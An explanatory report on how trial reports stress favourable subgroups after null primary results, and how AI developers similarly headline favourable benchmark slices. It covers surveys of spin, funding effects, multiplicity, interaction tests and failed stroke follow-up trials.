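# Favourable subgroups after disappointing results: clinical trial reports and AI model reports compared

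## What are trial subgroups, benchmark slices and model reports?

A clinical trial tests whether a treatment helps patients, and a benchmark tests how well an AI model does on a set of questions or tasks. Each produces an overall result, which the people reporting it can break into parts. Two invented cases show how one part can become the headline result.

A drug company gives a new heart drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. Before the trial, it said it would count how many in each group died or went into hospital within a year. The count is 200 on the drug and 204 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. An analyst then sorts the patients by age. Among those under 60, 48 of 400 on the drug (12%) died or went into hospital, compared with 68 of 400 on the placebo (17%). The company's press release is headlined "Drug cuts deaths and hospital stays in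 patients under 60".

An AI developer tests its new language model on 2,000 exam questions, 200 in each of ten subjects. The old model got 1,424 right and the new one gets 1,420, so the overall score falls from 71.2% to 71.0%, but the law score rises from 62% to 74%. The developer's announcement opens with "a leap in legal reasoning" and gives the overall score only in a table near the end.

Both headlines are true. But among patients aged 60 and over, 152 of 600 on the drug died or went into hospital, against 136 of 600 on the placebo, so anyone who believes that the drug protects younger patients should also worry that it harms older ones. Outside law, the new model got 28 fewer questions right than the old one. Some contrast of this kind is unavoidable. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) points out that when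 one group shows a larger effect than the average, the remaining patients must show a smaller one.

### Trials, primary outcomes and subgroups

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or a comparison group. The staff who enrol patients should not be able to see the allocation order, because a doctor who knew the next patient would get a placebo might hold back a very sick one. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. With enough patients, the two groups are roughly alike in age, severity of illness and factors nobody measured. A difference between them at the end then comes from either the treatment or luck.

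The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the treatment did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is below 0.05, though the strength of evidence changes gradually on either side of that threshold. In the invented trial, P is about 0.8. This does not prove the drug useless, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about four fewer bad outcomes per hundred patients to about three more. The company has a null result, meaning an overall result that does not show the hoped-for difference. Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, call such a trial "neutral" and keep "negative" for a trial that finds significant harm.

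The count of deaths and hospital admissions is the trial's primary outcome, the one result that researchers name in advance as the test of success. Researchers also use it to decide how many patients to enrol. If the company expected its drug to cut bad outcomes from 20% to 15%, it would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. It enrolled enough patients overall, but only 400 in each group were under 60, well below that number. This is typical, because researchers seldom plan a trial's size around its subgroups.

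Naming the test early matters because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can nearly always find a success. The company could have counted heart attacks, deaths alone or breathlessness, at three months or at twelve, and the more comparisons it made, the more likely it was that one would look good by chance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols (the plans that researchers write before a trial starts), recommends a single primary outcome partly for this reason. But up to 38% of trials in the studies it cites had several primary outcomes, and half of the protocols for one sample of trials published between 2002 and 2008 named none. Researchers also often publish a different primary outcome from the one in their protocol or registry entry, and the changes favour significant results. So even in medicine, the primary outcome is a reliable reference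 point only when researchers have recorded it where outsiders can check it.

A subgroup is a set of trial participants who share a characteristic, such as age, sex, region or stage of disease, and whose results researchers analyse separately. (Bath and colleagues instead call the characteristic itself, such as sex, the subgroup, and call men and women its "components".) Researchers should normally use a characteristic that they measure before treatment starts. Patients who kept taking their pills for a year, for instance, make a poor subgroup, because the drug's side effects may have affected who is in it.

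A subgroup analysis is prespecified if the researchers chose it before they saw the results and post hoc if they chose it afterwards. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* describes how reviewers for the US Preventive Services Task Force look for a plan written before anyone examines the data, preferably in the protocol and ideally with a prediction of which group will do better. The European Medicines Agency is stricter about protocols that merely list age among the factors for later analysis, which it does not count as prespecifying any particular interest in age. A report should make clear which kind each analysis is, and CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for trial reports, includes this distinction. In the invented case, whether the analysis was prespecified depends on how the cut at 60 was chosen. The company might have written in its protocol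 that the drug should work better in younger patients, for a stated biological reason, or the analyst might have tried 50, 55 and 65 first.

Subgroup analysis has legitimate uses. Patients differ, and a doctor treating an 80-year-old has good reason to ask whether a drug works at that age. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) lists four purposes: checking that an effect is consistent across important groups of patients, finding safety problems confined to some of them, establishing a benefit in a group the trial planned from the start to test, and exploring the results of a trial that showed no significant effect overall.

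Their example of CAPRIE, a trial comparing the drug clopidogrel with aspirin, shows that subgroups can affect decisions about a drug even when the overall result is good. Clopidogrel reduced the relative risk of heart attack, stroke and vascular death by 8.7% (P = 0.043). The reduction was 23.8% in patients with symptomatic peripheral arterial disease and 7.3% in those who had already had a heart attack, while patients with a previous stroke did slightly worse on clopidogrel than on aspirin. From the same figures, the authority for England and Wales concluded that the drug benefited the whole trial population, while its German counterpart accepted a benefit only in peripheral arterial disease.

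The use of subgroup analysis that matters most for the comparison with AI is exploring a trial after a non-significant overall result, and methodologists have given it surprisingly little attention. Tanniou and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on subgroup methods, of which 19 dealt only with consistency, 16 only with planned tests in a target group, and one only with this kind of exploration.

### Benchmarks, launch posts and system cards

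Most large benchmarks consist of smaller tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years a standard test of language models, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. The usual overall score is a weighted average. If subject *k* supplies $n_k$ of the $N$ questions and the model gets a share $s_k$ of them right, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, s_k .$$

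In the invented benchmark, law supplies a tenth of the questions. A gain of 12 points in law adds 1.2 points to the total, and an average loss of about 1.6 points in the other nine subjects subtracts 1.4. Some benchmarks instead weight every subject equally, however many questions it has, so an overall score depends on how much weight someone decided to give each subject.

A slice is a part of an evaluation that a developer reports separately, such as one domain, language, type of task or group of users. There are honest reasons to look at slices, as there are with subgroups. Chan recalls in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU, while OpenAI's code-davinci-002, from the GPT-3.5 family, scored 65%. Yet OpenAI's model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, so the overall MMLU score would have misled anyone who wanted a model to write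 software.

Benchmark slices are only partly like trial subgroups. A slice by user group is close to a trial subgroup because it divides people, but a slice by subject divides questions. Both models answer all the questions, so nothing corresponds to the random allocation of patients. A bigger difference is that the drug company had committed to one count before it saw the results. Developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from, as Chan notes, and they can present a model without ever having said which score they would judge its success by.

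Developers present results in two main kinds of document. The launch post publicly introduces a new model as a product and gives its headline results to customers, journalists and competitors. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the announcement referred to "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks" and compared the model's 86.8% on MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chan writes that people use such numbers to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use, but that a gap of 0.4 points probably means very little.

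The system card, which some developers call a model card, is a longer document on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. Developers cite the results in these documents to support claims about how risky a model is, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Governments and outside researchers need these results to judge whether a developer is being too careless or too cautious. Several companies also treat publishing the documents as part of their safety policies, which describe how they will manage severe risks.

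System cards often look like scientific papers. Researchers reporting trials have had CONSORT, a guideline on what to include, but McCaslin and colleagues found no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. They also found that developers often left out basic details of their methods. In addition, the in-house teams and outside evaluators who run the tests tend to work to commercial deadlines. Under these conditions, reports are likely to have gaps even when nobody wants to hide anything.

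"Model reports" here means both a developer's launch posts and its system cards, although McCaslin and colleagues use the term for system cards alone. The difference between the two matters when judging a particular case. The invented developer could lead with law in its launch post and report all ten subjects in its system card. Most of its readers would then know only about law, even though the developer had disclosed everything.

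### Spin, salvaging and the question of motive

Researchers who study trial reports call what the drug company did "spin". Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, define spin as reporting that highlights a treatment's benefit although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distracts the reader from that lack of difference. Two readers examined 72 reports of trials with null primary outcomes and found spin in the conclusions of more than half the abstracts. The definition applies to authors "whatever their motive", so the readers could identify spin from the report and the primary result without guessing intent.

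*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026), which covers trials in a bone marrow cancer, lists several categories of spin, including "subgroup emphasis", optimistic language (such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging"), emphasis on secondary outcomes, and unsupported claims that two treatments are equivalent. "Salvaging" is a plain label, not an established technical term, for the kind of spin that stresses a favourable subgroup or slice after a disappointing overall result. Readers looking for the medical literature will find it under "spin".

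The label does suggest a motive, but motives after a failed trial are mixed. In an article quoted by Gelman (2018), the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee asks why researchers persist in "parsing a dead study". He answers that drug companies want to make their products look good, but also that researchers want to understand why a medicine did not work, and the subgroups are an obvious place to look. Both motives can lead to the same table of subgroups, and the same person can have both.

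Both motives are triggered by a disappointing overall result, and there is some evidence of this in trials. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects*, a primer on how treatment effects vary between patients, cites reviews suggesting that researchers often turn to subgroups when they find no significant effect in the whole trial population. *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* (2026), on heart failure trials, says that subgroup analyses after null trials are often done "in the hope of finding some encouraging post hoc signal".

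The order of events is much harder to see for AI. Chan reports that companies very commonly emphasise performance on the narrow set of tasks their models do well. This selection doesn't require a disappointing result, since marketing departments also lead with their best numbers when results are good. Chan also warns that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, because it is difficult to measure what a model can do.

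The developer in the invented launch post may have built the model for law firms and planned from the start to lead with the law score. It may lead every launch with whichever subject improved most. Or it may have meant to announce a higher overall score, found that there wasn't one, and looked for something else to report. The post would be identical in all three cases, but only in the last did the flat overall score cause the choice of headline. If the developer would still have led with law had the overall score risen to 78%, the post is only a case of selective display. Otherwise, the developer has done what the drug company did with its patients under 60.

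## How often do trial reports turn to subgroups after a null result?

Somewhat more than half of published reports of null trials contain some kind of spin, but in most surveys only about one in ten stresses a favourable subgroup. Using the larger figure to measure how often reports turn to subgroups overstates the practice several times over.

### Spin in general and the subgroup form

Researchers measure spin by collecting trials whose primary outcome was not significant and having two readers assess each report with a checklist. Boutron and colleagues established this method. Their paper, *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, covered 72 null trials drawn from 616 reports published in December 2006. Spin appeared in 18% of titles, 38% of the results sections of abstracts and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. In the main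 text, it appeared in 29% of results sections and 50% of conclusions. In 17 of the 72 abstracts, the conclusion discussed only how effective the treatment was.

Later surveys found broadly similar rates of spin. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 studies of spin. Five measurements covered abstracts of null trials that had set out to show one treatment was better than another, and the share with spin ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of 60.5%. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%).

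These totals combine many practices, including subgroup emphasis. Khan, Lateef and colleagues counted the practices separately in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019). They examined 93 heart and circulation trials with null primary outcomes, published in six leading journals between 2015 and 2017. Spin appeared in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. But only 10 abstracts (11%) stressed a significant subgroup in their results section, as did 9% of the main texts in their results sections and 6% in their discussions. With so few cases, the 11% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%.

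*Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) examined 166 noninferiority trials of cancer treatments published from 2010 to 2019. Such trials test whether a new treatment, perhaps a safer or simpler one, is worse than the usual treatment by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Fifty-two of the trials failed to show this. Three-quarters of those 52 reports contained spin, but only four (8%) stressed a subgroup in the results section of the abstract.

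Two surveys of other specialties also report subgroup spin separately from other kinds. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* covers trials from 2019 and 2020, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* covers 51 null trials in children's dentistry. The table compares all four surveys on the same part of the trial reports.

| Null trials surveyed | Number | Spin anywhere in the abstract | Subgroup emphasis in the abstract's results section |
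|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 93 | 57% | 11% |
| Noninferiority cancer trials | 52 | 65% | 8% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | about 60 | 37% | 5% |
| Children's dentistry | 51 | 78% | 2% |

Fields with more spin do not always emphasise subgroups more. Dentistry has the most spin but the least subgroup emphasis, because dental researchers used other kinds of spin, such as pointing out that patients improved during the trial without comparing them with the other group.

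The right-hand column probably slightly understates how often reports turn to subgroups, since authors can leave a subgroup out of the results and bring it up later. In the obstetrics survey, 12% of discussion sections stressed a subgroup. Checklists also tend to merge categories for the conclusions. Ito and colleagues counted 19 abstracts whose conclusions stressed a subgroup or a secondary outcome (a result the trial measured besides its primary one). Ten of these acknowledged the failed primary outcome and nine did not mention it, but Ito and colleagues did not record how many of the 19 involved subgroups.

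The survey of myeloma trials, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 14 of 22 reports of null trials (64%), in line with the other surveys. The share across all 71 reports was lower, at 25 (35%), because 46 of the trials had succeeded. Six of the 71 reports (8%) emphasised subgroups, but the survey does not divide these six by trial result. Even if all six came from null trials, the share there would be 27%, less than half the share with any spin. One of the six came from a trial by Bernal-Mizrachi and colleagues, where an interim analysis showed no significant difference in how many patients responded to treatment. The trial report described a "trend to higher response" in an exploratory subgroup, although the P value there was 0.1.

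This survey also includes successful trials. It found spin in 64% of null trials and 20% of successful ones, and the difference remained after adjusting for funding, trial phase and other features. Part of the gap comes from the checklist, because one of its categories, blaming a null result on the trial's design, can't apply to a successful trial.

Spin also varies in severity. Most of the spun conclusions Khan and colleagues found either admitted the null result or expressed some uncertainty. Only five of the 93 abstracts had a conclusion that ignored the null result, expressed no doubt and called for no further trials. Chiu and colleagues pooled earlier surveys and put 30% of abstracts in the most severe class.

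### Does industry funding make a difference?

*The influence of study characteristics on reporting of subgroup analyses* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2011) tested whether industry-funded trials are especially likely to report subgroup analyses after a null result. The study used a random sample of 469 trials published in 2007 in 118 core medical journals, half from the five most cited journals and half from the rest. It recorded whether each report contained any subgroup analysis, favourable or not, but did not assess spin.

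Subgroup analyses turned out to be common whatever the result. They appeared in 86 of the 175 null trials (49%) and 121 of the 294 successful ones (41%), a difference that chance could explain. The pattern changed once Sun and colleagues took account of who had paid:

| | Null primary outcome | Significant primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded trials reporting subgroups | 67% | 48% |
| Other trials reporting subgroups | 40% | 37% |

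(The text of the paper gives the two percentages for significant trials the other way round, but only this order fits its own totals and its unadjusted odds ratio of 1.58.)

The study's main result is that, among null trials, 67% of industry-funded trials reported subgroups, compared with 40% of the others. These percentages correspond to odds of about 2 to 1 and 2 to 3, giving a raw odds ratio of about 3. After adjustment for the journal, the trial's size, whether it involved surgery and the number of primary outcomes, the odds ratio was 2.29 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 4.72). The corresponding ratio of probabilities would be smaller. Among trials with significant primary outcomes, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.79 (0.46 to 1.36), so there was no clear difference between sponsors.

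An association can be significant in null trials and non-significant in successful ones without truly differing between the two. Sun and colleagues therefore used an interaction test to check whether the association between industry funding and subgroup reporting differed between null and successful trials, and got a P value of 0.021. The same model also provides the comparison closest to salvaging, between null and successful trials with the same kind of sponsor. In trials without industry funding, the odds of reporting subgroups were almost the same after a null result as after a successful one (odds ratio 0.97). In industry-funded trials, the odds were about 2.8 times as high after a null result (0.97 multiplied by the interaction ratio of 2.88).

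Sun and colleagues point out that their finding is itself a subgroup finding from a study with otherwise unexciting results. In its favour, they had published a protocol, predicted the direction of the effect and tested no other subgroup hypothesis. They had also given their reasoning in advance, which was that a sponsor gains little from subgroups after a successful trial, because doctors will consider the drug for every eligible patient, whereas after a failed trial doctors are unlikely to consider it for anyone unless some group seems to benefit.

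Regulatory requirements do not easily explain why the gap between sponsors appears only in null trials. Regulators typically require companies to plan subgroup analyses, which is an innocent reason for doing them, but they ask for the plan before the result is known. The industry-funded trials also used weaker methods. After adjustment, their odds of specifying subgroup hypotheses in advance were about half those of other trials, as were their odds of using an interaction test.

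The largest later study found no clear link between funding and subgroup reporting. *Description of subgroup reporting in clinical trials of chronic diseases* (Wei, Butterly and colleagues, 2024) identified 2,235 drug trials in the American trials register, each with at least 300 participants. Of the 1,082 with published results, 524 (48%) reported subgroups. The odds ratio for industry sponsorship was 1.58 (confidence interval 0.94 to 2.69).

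Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier studies found an association and theirs did not. Most earlier studies covered only prominent journals or only trials with available protocols, whereas theirs included papers wherever they appeared. Alternatively, industry and non-industry trials might differ in some way that nobody measured. The point about journals applies only partly to Sun and colleagues, who took half their sample from less cited journals.

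A more important difference is that Wei and colleagues did not separate null trials from successful ones. If sponsors turn to subgroups mainly after failure, combining the two kinds of trial will dilute the effect. The estimate is also imprecise, partly because only about a tenth of the trials had a non-industry sponsor, and its confidence interval includes the 2.29 that Sun and colleagues found in null trials. The 2024 study therefore does not support a general link between industry funding and subgroup reporting, but it did not test the narrower claim about null trials, which still rests mainly on one sample of trials from 2007.

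The evidence linking industry funding to spin as a whole is weaker still. Khan and colleagues found no significant association with funding, and industry-funded trials had somewhat less spin than those with non-profit funding. In the noninferiority cancer trials, reports without commercial funding had about five times the odds of containing spin, but there were only 52 trials and the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 22. Spin was also more common in myeloma trials with only non-profit funding (8 of 12) than in those with industry money (14 of 54). But only 5 of those 12 non-profit trials had met their primary outcome, compared with 30 of the 37 funded by industry alone, and the association with funding was no longer significant after adjustment for this and other differences.

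Academic researchers have their own reasons to present a null result favourably. Khan and colleagues mention that publication in a leading journal brings career advancement and future grants. Sponsors may also influence which analyses a paper includes without making its abstract more misleading than an academic's.

### Motives and unpublished analyses

None of these surveys can establish why an author stressed a subgroup. The myeloma researchers acknowledge that some optimistic language may reflect an honest clinical reading of the data. Recognising spin is also partly a matter of judgement. The two readers in the cardiovascular survey had agreement scores between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the section, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers also usually know who wrote and paid for the trial. Only two of the 34 surveys of published research that Chiu and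 colleagues reviewed hid the author, funder or journal from the people assessing spin.

The method also requires a clear primary outcome to identify spin, so Khan and colleagues left out trials without one.

The number of analyses that researchers ran but never published is even harder to recover, because a report with one favourable subgroup looks the same whether they tested one subgroup or fifty. Sun and colleagues made a rough estimate by multiplying the number of patient characteristics mentioned in each report by the number of outcomes. Among trials that reported subgroups, the median was 9 analyses with industry funding and 6.5 without, and the highest estimate for a single trial was 144. In one industry-funded trial of the heart drug ivabradine, the investigators claimed likely benefits for patients with a resting heart rate of 70 or more. Sun and colleagues estimated that the investigators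 had run about 99 subgroup analyses. These estimates exclude any analysis that the reports didn't mention.

*A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* summarises two studies that compared published subgroup analyses with earlier plans. Boonacker and colleagues (2011) compared the grant applications for 79 Dutch medical studies, not all of them randomised trials, with the final papers. Of 149 planned subgroup analyses, 103 never appeared, and 143 of the 189 that did appear were post hoc. Kasenda and colleagues (2014) examined the protocols of 515 trials. In 26% of the trials, the published report included subgroup analyses that were not in the protocol, and in 12% it left out analyses that were. About a third of published claims that a subgroup had been chosen in advance were not supported by the protocol.

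A mismatch of this kind shows that the analysis changed, but not necessarily because of the result. Researchers may drop a planned subgroup because too few such patients enrolled, or add one because a journal's reviewer asked for it. Showing salvaging would require checking all the analyses, including unpublished ones, to see whether favourable ones were more likely to be published. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) looked for research that had done this. It found 22 studies covering 3,140 trials. All 22 had looked for discrepancies, but none had tested whether researchers selected analyses for publication because of their results.

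## Why do favourable subgroups from null trials rarely hold up?

Most favourable subgroups in null trials are probably chance findings, and picking the best-looking one makes the benefit seem larger than it is. When researchers have run a follow-up trial in the favourable subgroup, the treatment has usually failed again. But there have been too few of these trials to estimate the failure rate reliably.

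### The number of comparisons

Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests whether its effect differs between men and women. At the usual threshold there is a 5% chance of a significant result by luck alone. Each further characteristic, such as age or region, brings another 5% chance. With *k* independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

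$$P(\text{at least one false finding}) = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^k .$$

Testing more subgroups makes a false positive more likely, a problem known as multiplicity. If a treatment has no effect and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 independent tests and about 54% for 15, the number of subgroups that investigators tested in ENOS, a stroke trial discussed by Bath and colleagues. The true figure is usually somewhat lower because patient characteristics overlap (older patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure). The same arithmetic applies to slices of a benchmark.

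After a null result, nearly every false difference between subgroups makes one of them look favourable. For example, if the overall effect is close to zero and men and women seem to respond differently, one sex must appear to benefit.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003 for 15 tests. This works only if readers know how many tests there were. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* (Hextrum and Bennett, 2018) describes a trial, NASCIS II, whose investigators never reported how many subgroups they had examined. The trial tested a high dose of the steroid methylprednisolone after spinal cord injury. The primary outcome was null, but the investigators emphasised a significant benefit in patients treated within eight hours. They had designed the trial for treatment within 12 hours and had not specified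 the eight-hour cut-off in advance. Hextrum and Bennett suspect that the investigators tried other cut-offs too.

The investigators in ISIS-2, a heart attack trial with about 17,000 patients, used astrology to show how easily chance produces a subgroup finding. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) retells the analysis. Aspirin clearly worked, with 804 deaths within a month on aspirin and 1,016 on placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by their 12 birth signs, picked out the signs with the least promising results and combined them.

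| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini but appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns. Because aspirin worked in the trial overall, the chance finding that stood out was a group that seemed not to benefit. In a null trial, the same search would turn up a group that seemed to benefit by chance.

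Doctors have acted on subgroup findings that had little evidence behind them. A 1978 trial of aspirin in people at risk of stroke included 585 patients, only 179 of them women, and a subgroup analysis suggested that women did not benefit. According to Hextrum and Bennett, the American drug regulator then approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

### Why the best-looking subgroup is exaggerated

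Each subgroup's result combines the treatment's real effect with luck. The subgroup with the best result tends to have had good luck, so its estimate overstates the real effect on average.

This error can be large. Suppose the 2,000 patients in the invented heart drug trial came equally from ten regions, with 100 on the drug and 100 on placebo in each. Suppose also that the drug did nothing and that 20% of patients everywhere died or went into hospital. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically differs from the truth by chance, would be about 5.7 percentage points in each region. The best of ten such results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth. So in the most favourable region, the useless drug would typically seem to cut bad outcomes by almost nine percentage points, or nearly half. In the other nine regions, the drug would look about one point worse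 on average than it really was.

León and Anderson (2026) point out in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* that an estimate is inflated whenever researchers single out a subgroup for its extreme result, even if they listed the subgroups in advance. They propose a correction that repeats the search on many randomly reweighted copies of the trial data, estimates how much selection tends to inflate the result, and subtracts that amount. But an analyst needs to know the rule the researchers used to choose the subgroup, and published reports seldom give one.

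The exaggeration also undermines follow-up trials, because researchers use the first estimate to decide how many patients they need. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a drug that seems to reduce the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, which makes 500 patients look like enough for a confirmatory trial. If the real reduction is 8%, 500 is far too few, and the trial will probably be null even though the drug has some effect.

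A follow-up trial can be too small even when the first estimate is exactly right. Bath and colleagues note that if the subgroup result only just reached significance, a new trial with the same number of patients has a 50% chance of reaching it again, because the new result is as likely to be smaller than the first as larger.

### Significant in one group but not in another

Researchers often support a subgroup claim by testing the treatment separately in each group. Suppose a drug cuts bad outcomes by 5 points in men and 4 points in women, with a standard error of 2.5 points in each. The result is significant in men (P = 0.046) but not in women (P = 0.11). The two effects are almost the same, but a reader who looks only at significance could wrongly conclude that the drug works only in men.

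An interaction test, like the one Sun and colleagues used in their survey, avoids this mistake. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the effects in the two groups and $SE_1$ and $SE_2$ are their standard errors, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}} .$$

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. For the men and women above, the difference is 1 point with a standard error of 3.5, so *z* is about 0.3 and P is about 0.8. There is no sign that the drug works differently in the two sexes.

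*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) measured how often interaction tests and separate tests within each subgroup produce false differences. It simulated trials in which the treatment had the same effect in every subgroup. Interaction tests found a difference in 5% of the simulations, as expected. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of them, depending on whether the treatment worked at all. Most often, the treatment seemed to work in only one subgroup.

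The error rate is higher when the treatment works, because each half of a split trial has too few patients to detect the benefit reliably. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit has only about a 50% chance of detecting it in each half of its patients, so about half the time the result will be significant in one half and not the other. With a useless treatment, this happens about 10% of the time, which is still double the error rate of the interaction test.

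However, an interaction test does not correct for multiplicity. In the invented heart trial, a test comparing patients under 60 with older ones gives P = 0.03, so the company's headline result passes. That would be modest evidence if the company had predicted an age difference and tested nothing else, but very weak evidence if its analyst had tried ten characteristics. Even the astrological result passes. Assuming that aspirin and placebo patients were equally numerous within each set of signs, comparing Libra and Gemini with the rest gives P between 0.01 and 0.02. The investigators had picked that pair from 66 possible pairs after looking at all 12 signs.

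Interaction tests also miss most real differences. In a trial split into two equal groups, each group's estimated effect has twice the variance (the square of the standard error) of the overall estimate. The difference between the groups has four times the variance, and so double the standard error, which means researchers need four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the overall effect. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), the same team calculated that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an equally large interaction. According to the 2001 study, detecting a difference less than a fifth as large as the overall effect would take at least 100 times as many patients.

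Low power makes a non-significant interaction test poor evidence that everyone responds alike. It also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible differences, of which 100 are real and as large as the effect the trial could detect overall. They will find 29 of the 100 real differences and get 45 false positives from the other 900, so about 60% of their significant findings will be wrong.

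### Subgroups that the treatment helps to form

The problems described so far arise from chance. Outcome-defined subgroups, which depend on something that happens after the trial begins, can mislead no matter how large the trial is.

Take a heart drug that has no effect on the disease but has unpleasant side effects. The trial has 1,000 patients in each group, of whom 300 are frail and 700 robust. Over the year, 40% of frail patients and 12% of robust patients die or go into hospital, whichever treatment they receive. The side effects lead 200 of the frail patients on the drug to stop taking it, while everybody on placebo continues. An analyst then compares only the patients who kept taking their pills:

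| Patients who kept taking their pills | Frail | Robust | Died or went into hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 100 | 700 | 124 of 800 (15.5%) |
| Placebo | 300 | 700 | 204 of 1,000 (20.4%) |

The useless drug now appears to prevent about a quarter of bad outcomes (P = 0.007). Randomisation had made the two groups alike, but the drug removed frail patients from one of them. An interaction test can't correct this bias, and a follow-up trial analysed in the same way would reproduce the false result.

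Deaths can also remove patients from a comparison. In a small trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, nine of the 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Only 58 patients had heart recordings at week six. Severe irregularities appeared in 2 of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo, and the investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against these irregularities. But the patients who died may have had the worst heart rhythms, in which case the drug group looked healthier partly because its sickest patients were missing.

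### What happened in follow-up trials

The most direct way to check a favourable subgroup is to run a new trial in the same kind of patients. Bath and colleagues describe five stroke treatments that researchers tested this way after a null trial.

| Treatment | First trial (patients) | Favourable subgroup | Interaction P value | Follow-up trial (patients) | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
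| Piracetam | PASS (927) | Treated within 7 hours | Not reported | PASS-II (number not known) | Stopped early, never published |
| Clomethiazole | CLASS (1,360) | Severe stroke | 0.030 | CLASS-I (1,198) | Null |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | STICH (1,033) | Bleeding near the surface | 0.020 | STICH II (601) | Null |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | ENOS (4,011) | Treated within 6 hours | 0.031 | RIGHT-2 (1,149) | Null |
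| Nerinetide | ESCAPE-NA1 (1,105) | Not given the clot-dissolving drug alteplase | 0.033 | ESCAPE-NEXT (850) | Null |

None of the follow-up trials produced a positive result. The four reported interaction P values were between 0.020 and 0.033, so none would have survived a Bonferroni correction for even three subgroups. STICH, ENOS and ESCAPE-NA1 tested 12, 15 and 11 subgroups, respectively.

The evidence for a favourable subgroup was weakest for piracetam. The investigators had planned to compare patients treated before and after six hours, but found no benefit in the earlier group. They then moved the cut-off to seven hours, and the result was still not significant (P = 0.07). They stopped the follow-up trial, PASS-II, early because it was unlikely to succeed, and the manufacturer did not release the data when reviewers asked for them.

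Clomethiazole, a sedative that had protected the brain in some animal studies, looked much more promising. CLASS measured how many patients could manage most everyday activities after 90 days, defined as a score of at least 60 on the 100-point Barthel Index. Overall, 56.1% of patients on the drug and 54.8% on placebo reached that score, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among the 545 patients with total anterior circulation syndrome, the most severe type of stroke, 40.8% reached it on the drug and 29.8% on placebo.

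Doctors had recorded the type of stroke before treatment, so the drug could not have affected who was in this subgroup. However, the investigators had planned to measure severity on the Scandinavian Stroke Scale and turned to stroke type only afterwards. (Bath and colleagues print the same odds ratio for both definitions of severe stroke, 0.62, which matches the trial's percentages for stroke type.) Patients with milder strokes did slightly worse on the drug, and nobody had explained why it would protect the brain in severe strokes but not in milder ones.

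The follow-up trial tested the claim well. *Clomethiazole Acute Stroke Study in ischemic stroke (CLASS-I)* (2002) reports on 1,198 patients, of whom 96% had the severe type, more than twice as many as in the original subgroup. This time 42% reached the target score on the drug and 46% on placebo. The odds ratio for a good outcome was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.05), so the result leaned slightly towards harm. The drug did not improve any secondary outcome either. Half of the patients who received it became drowsy, which suggests that enough reached the brain.

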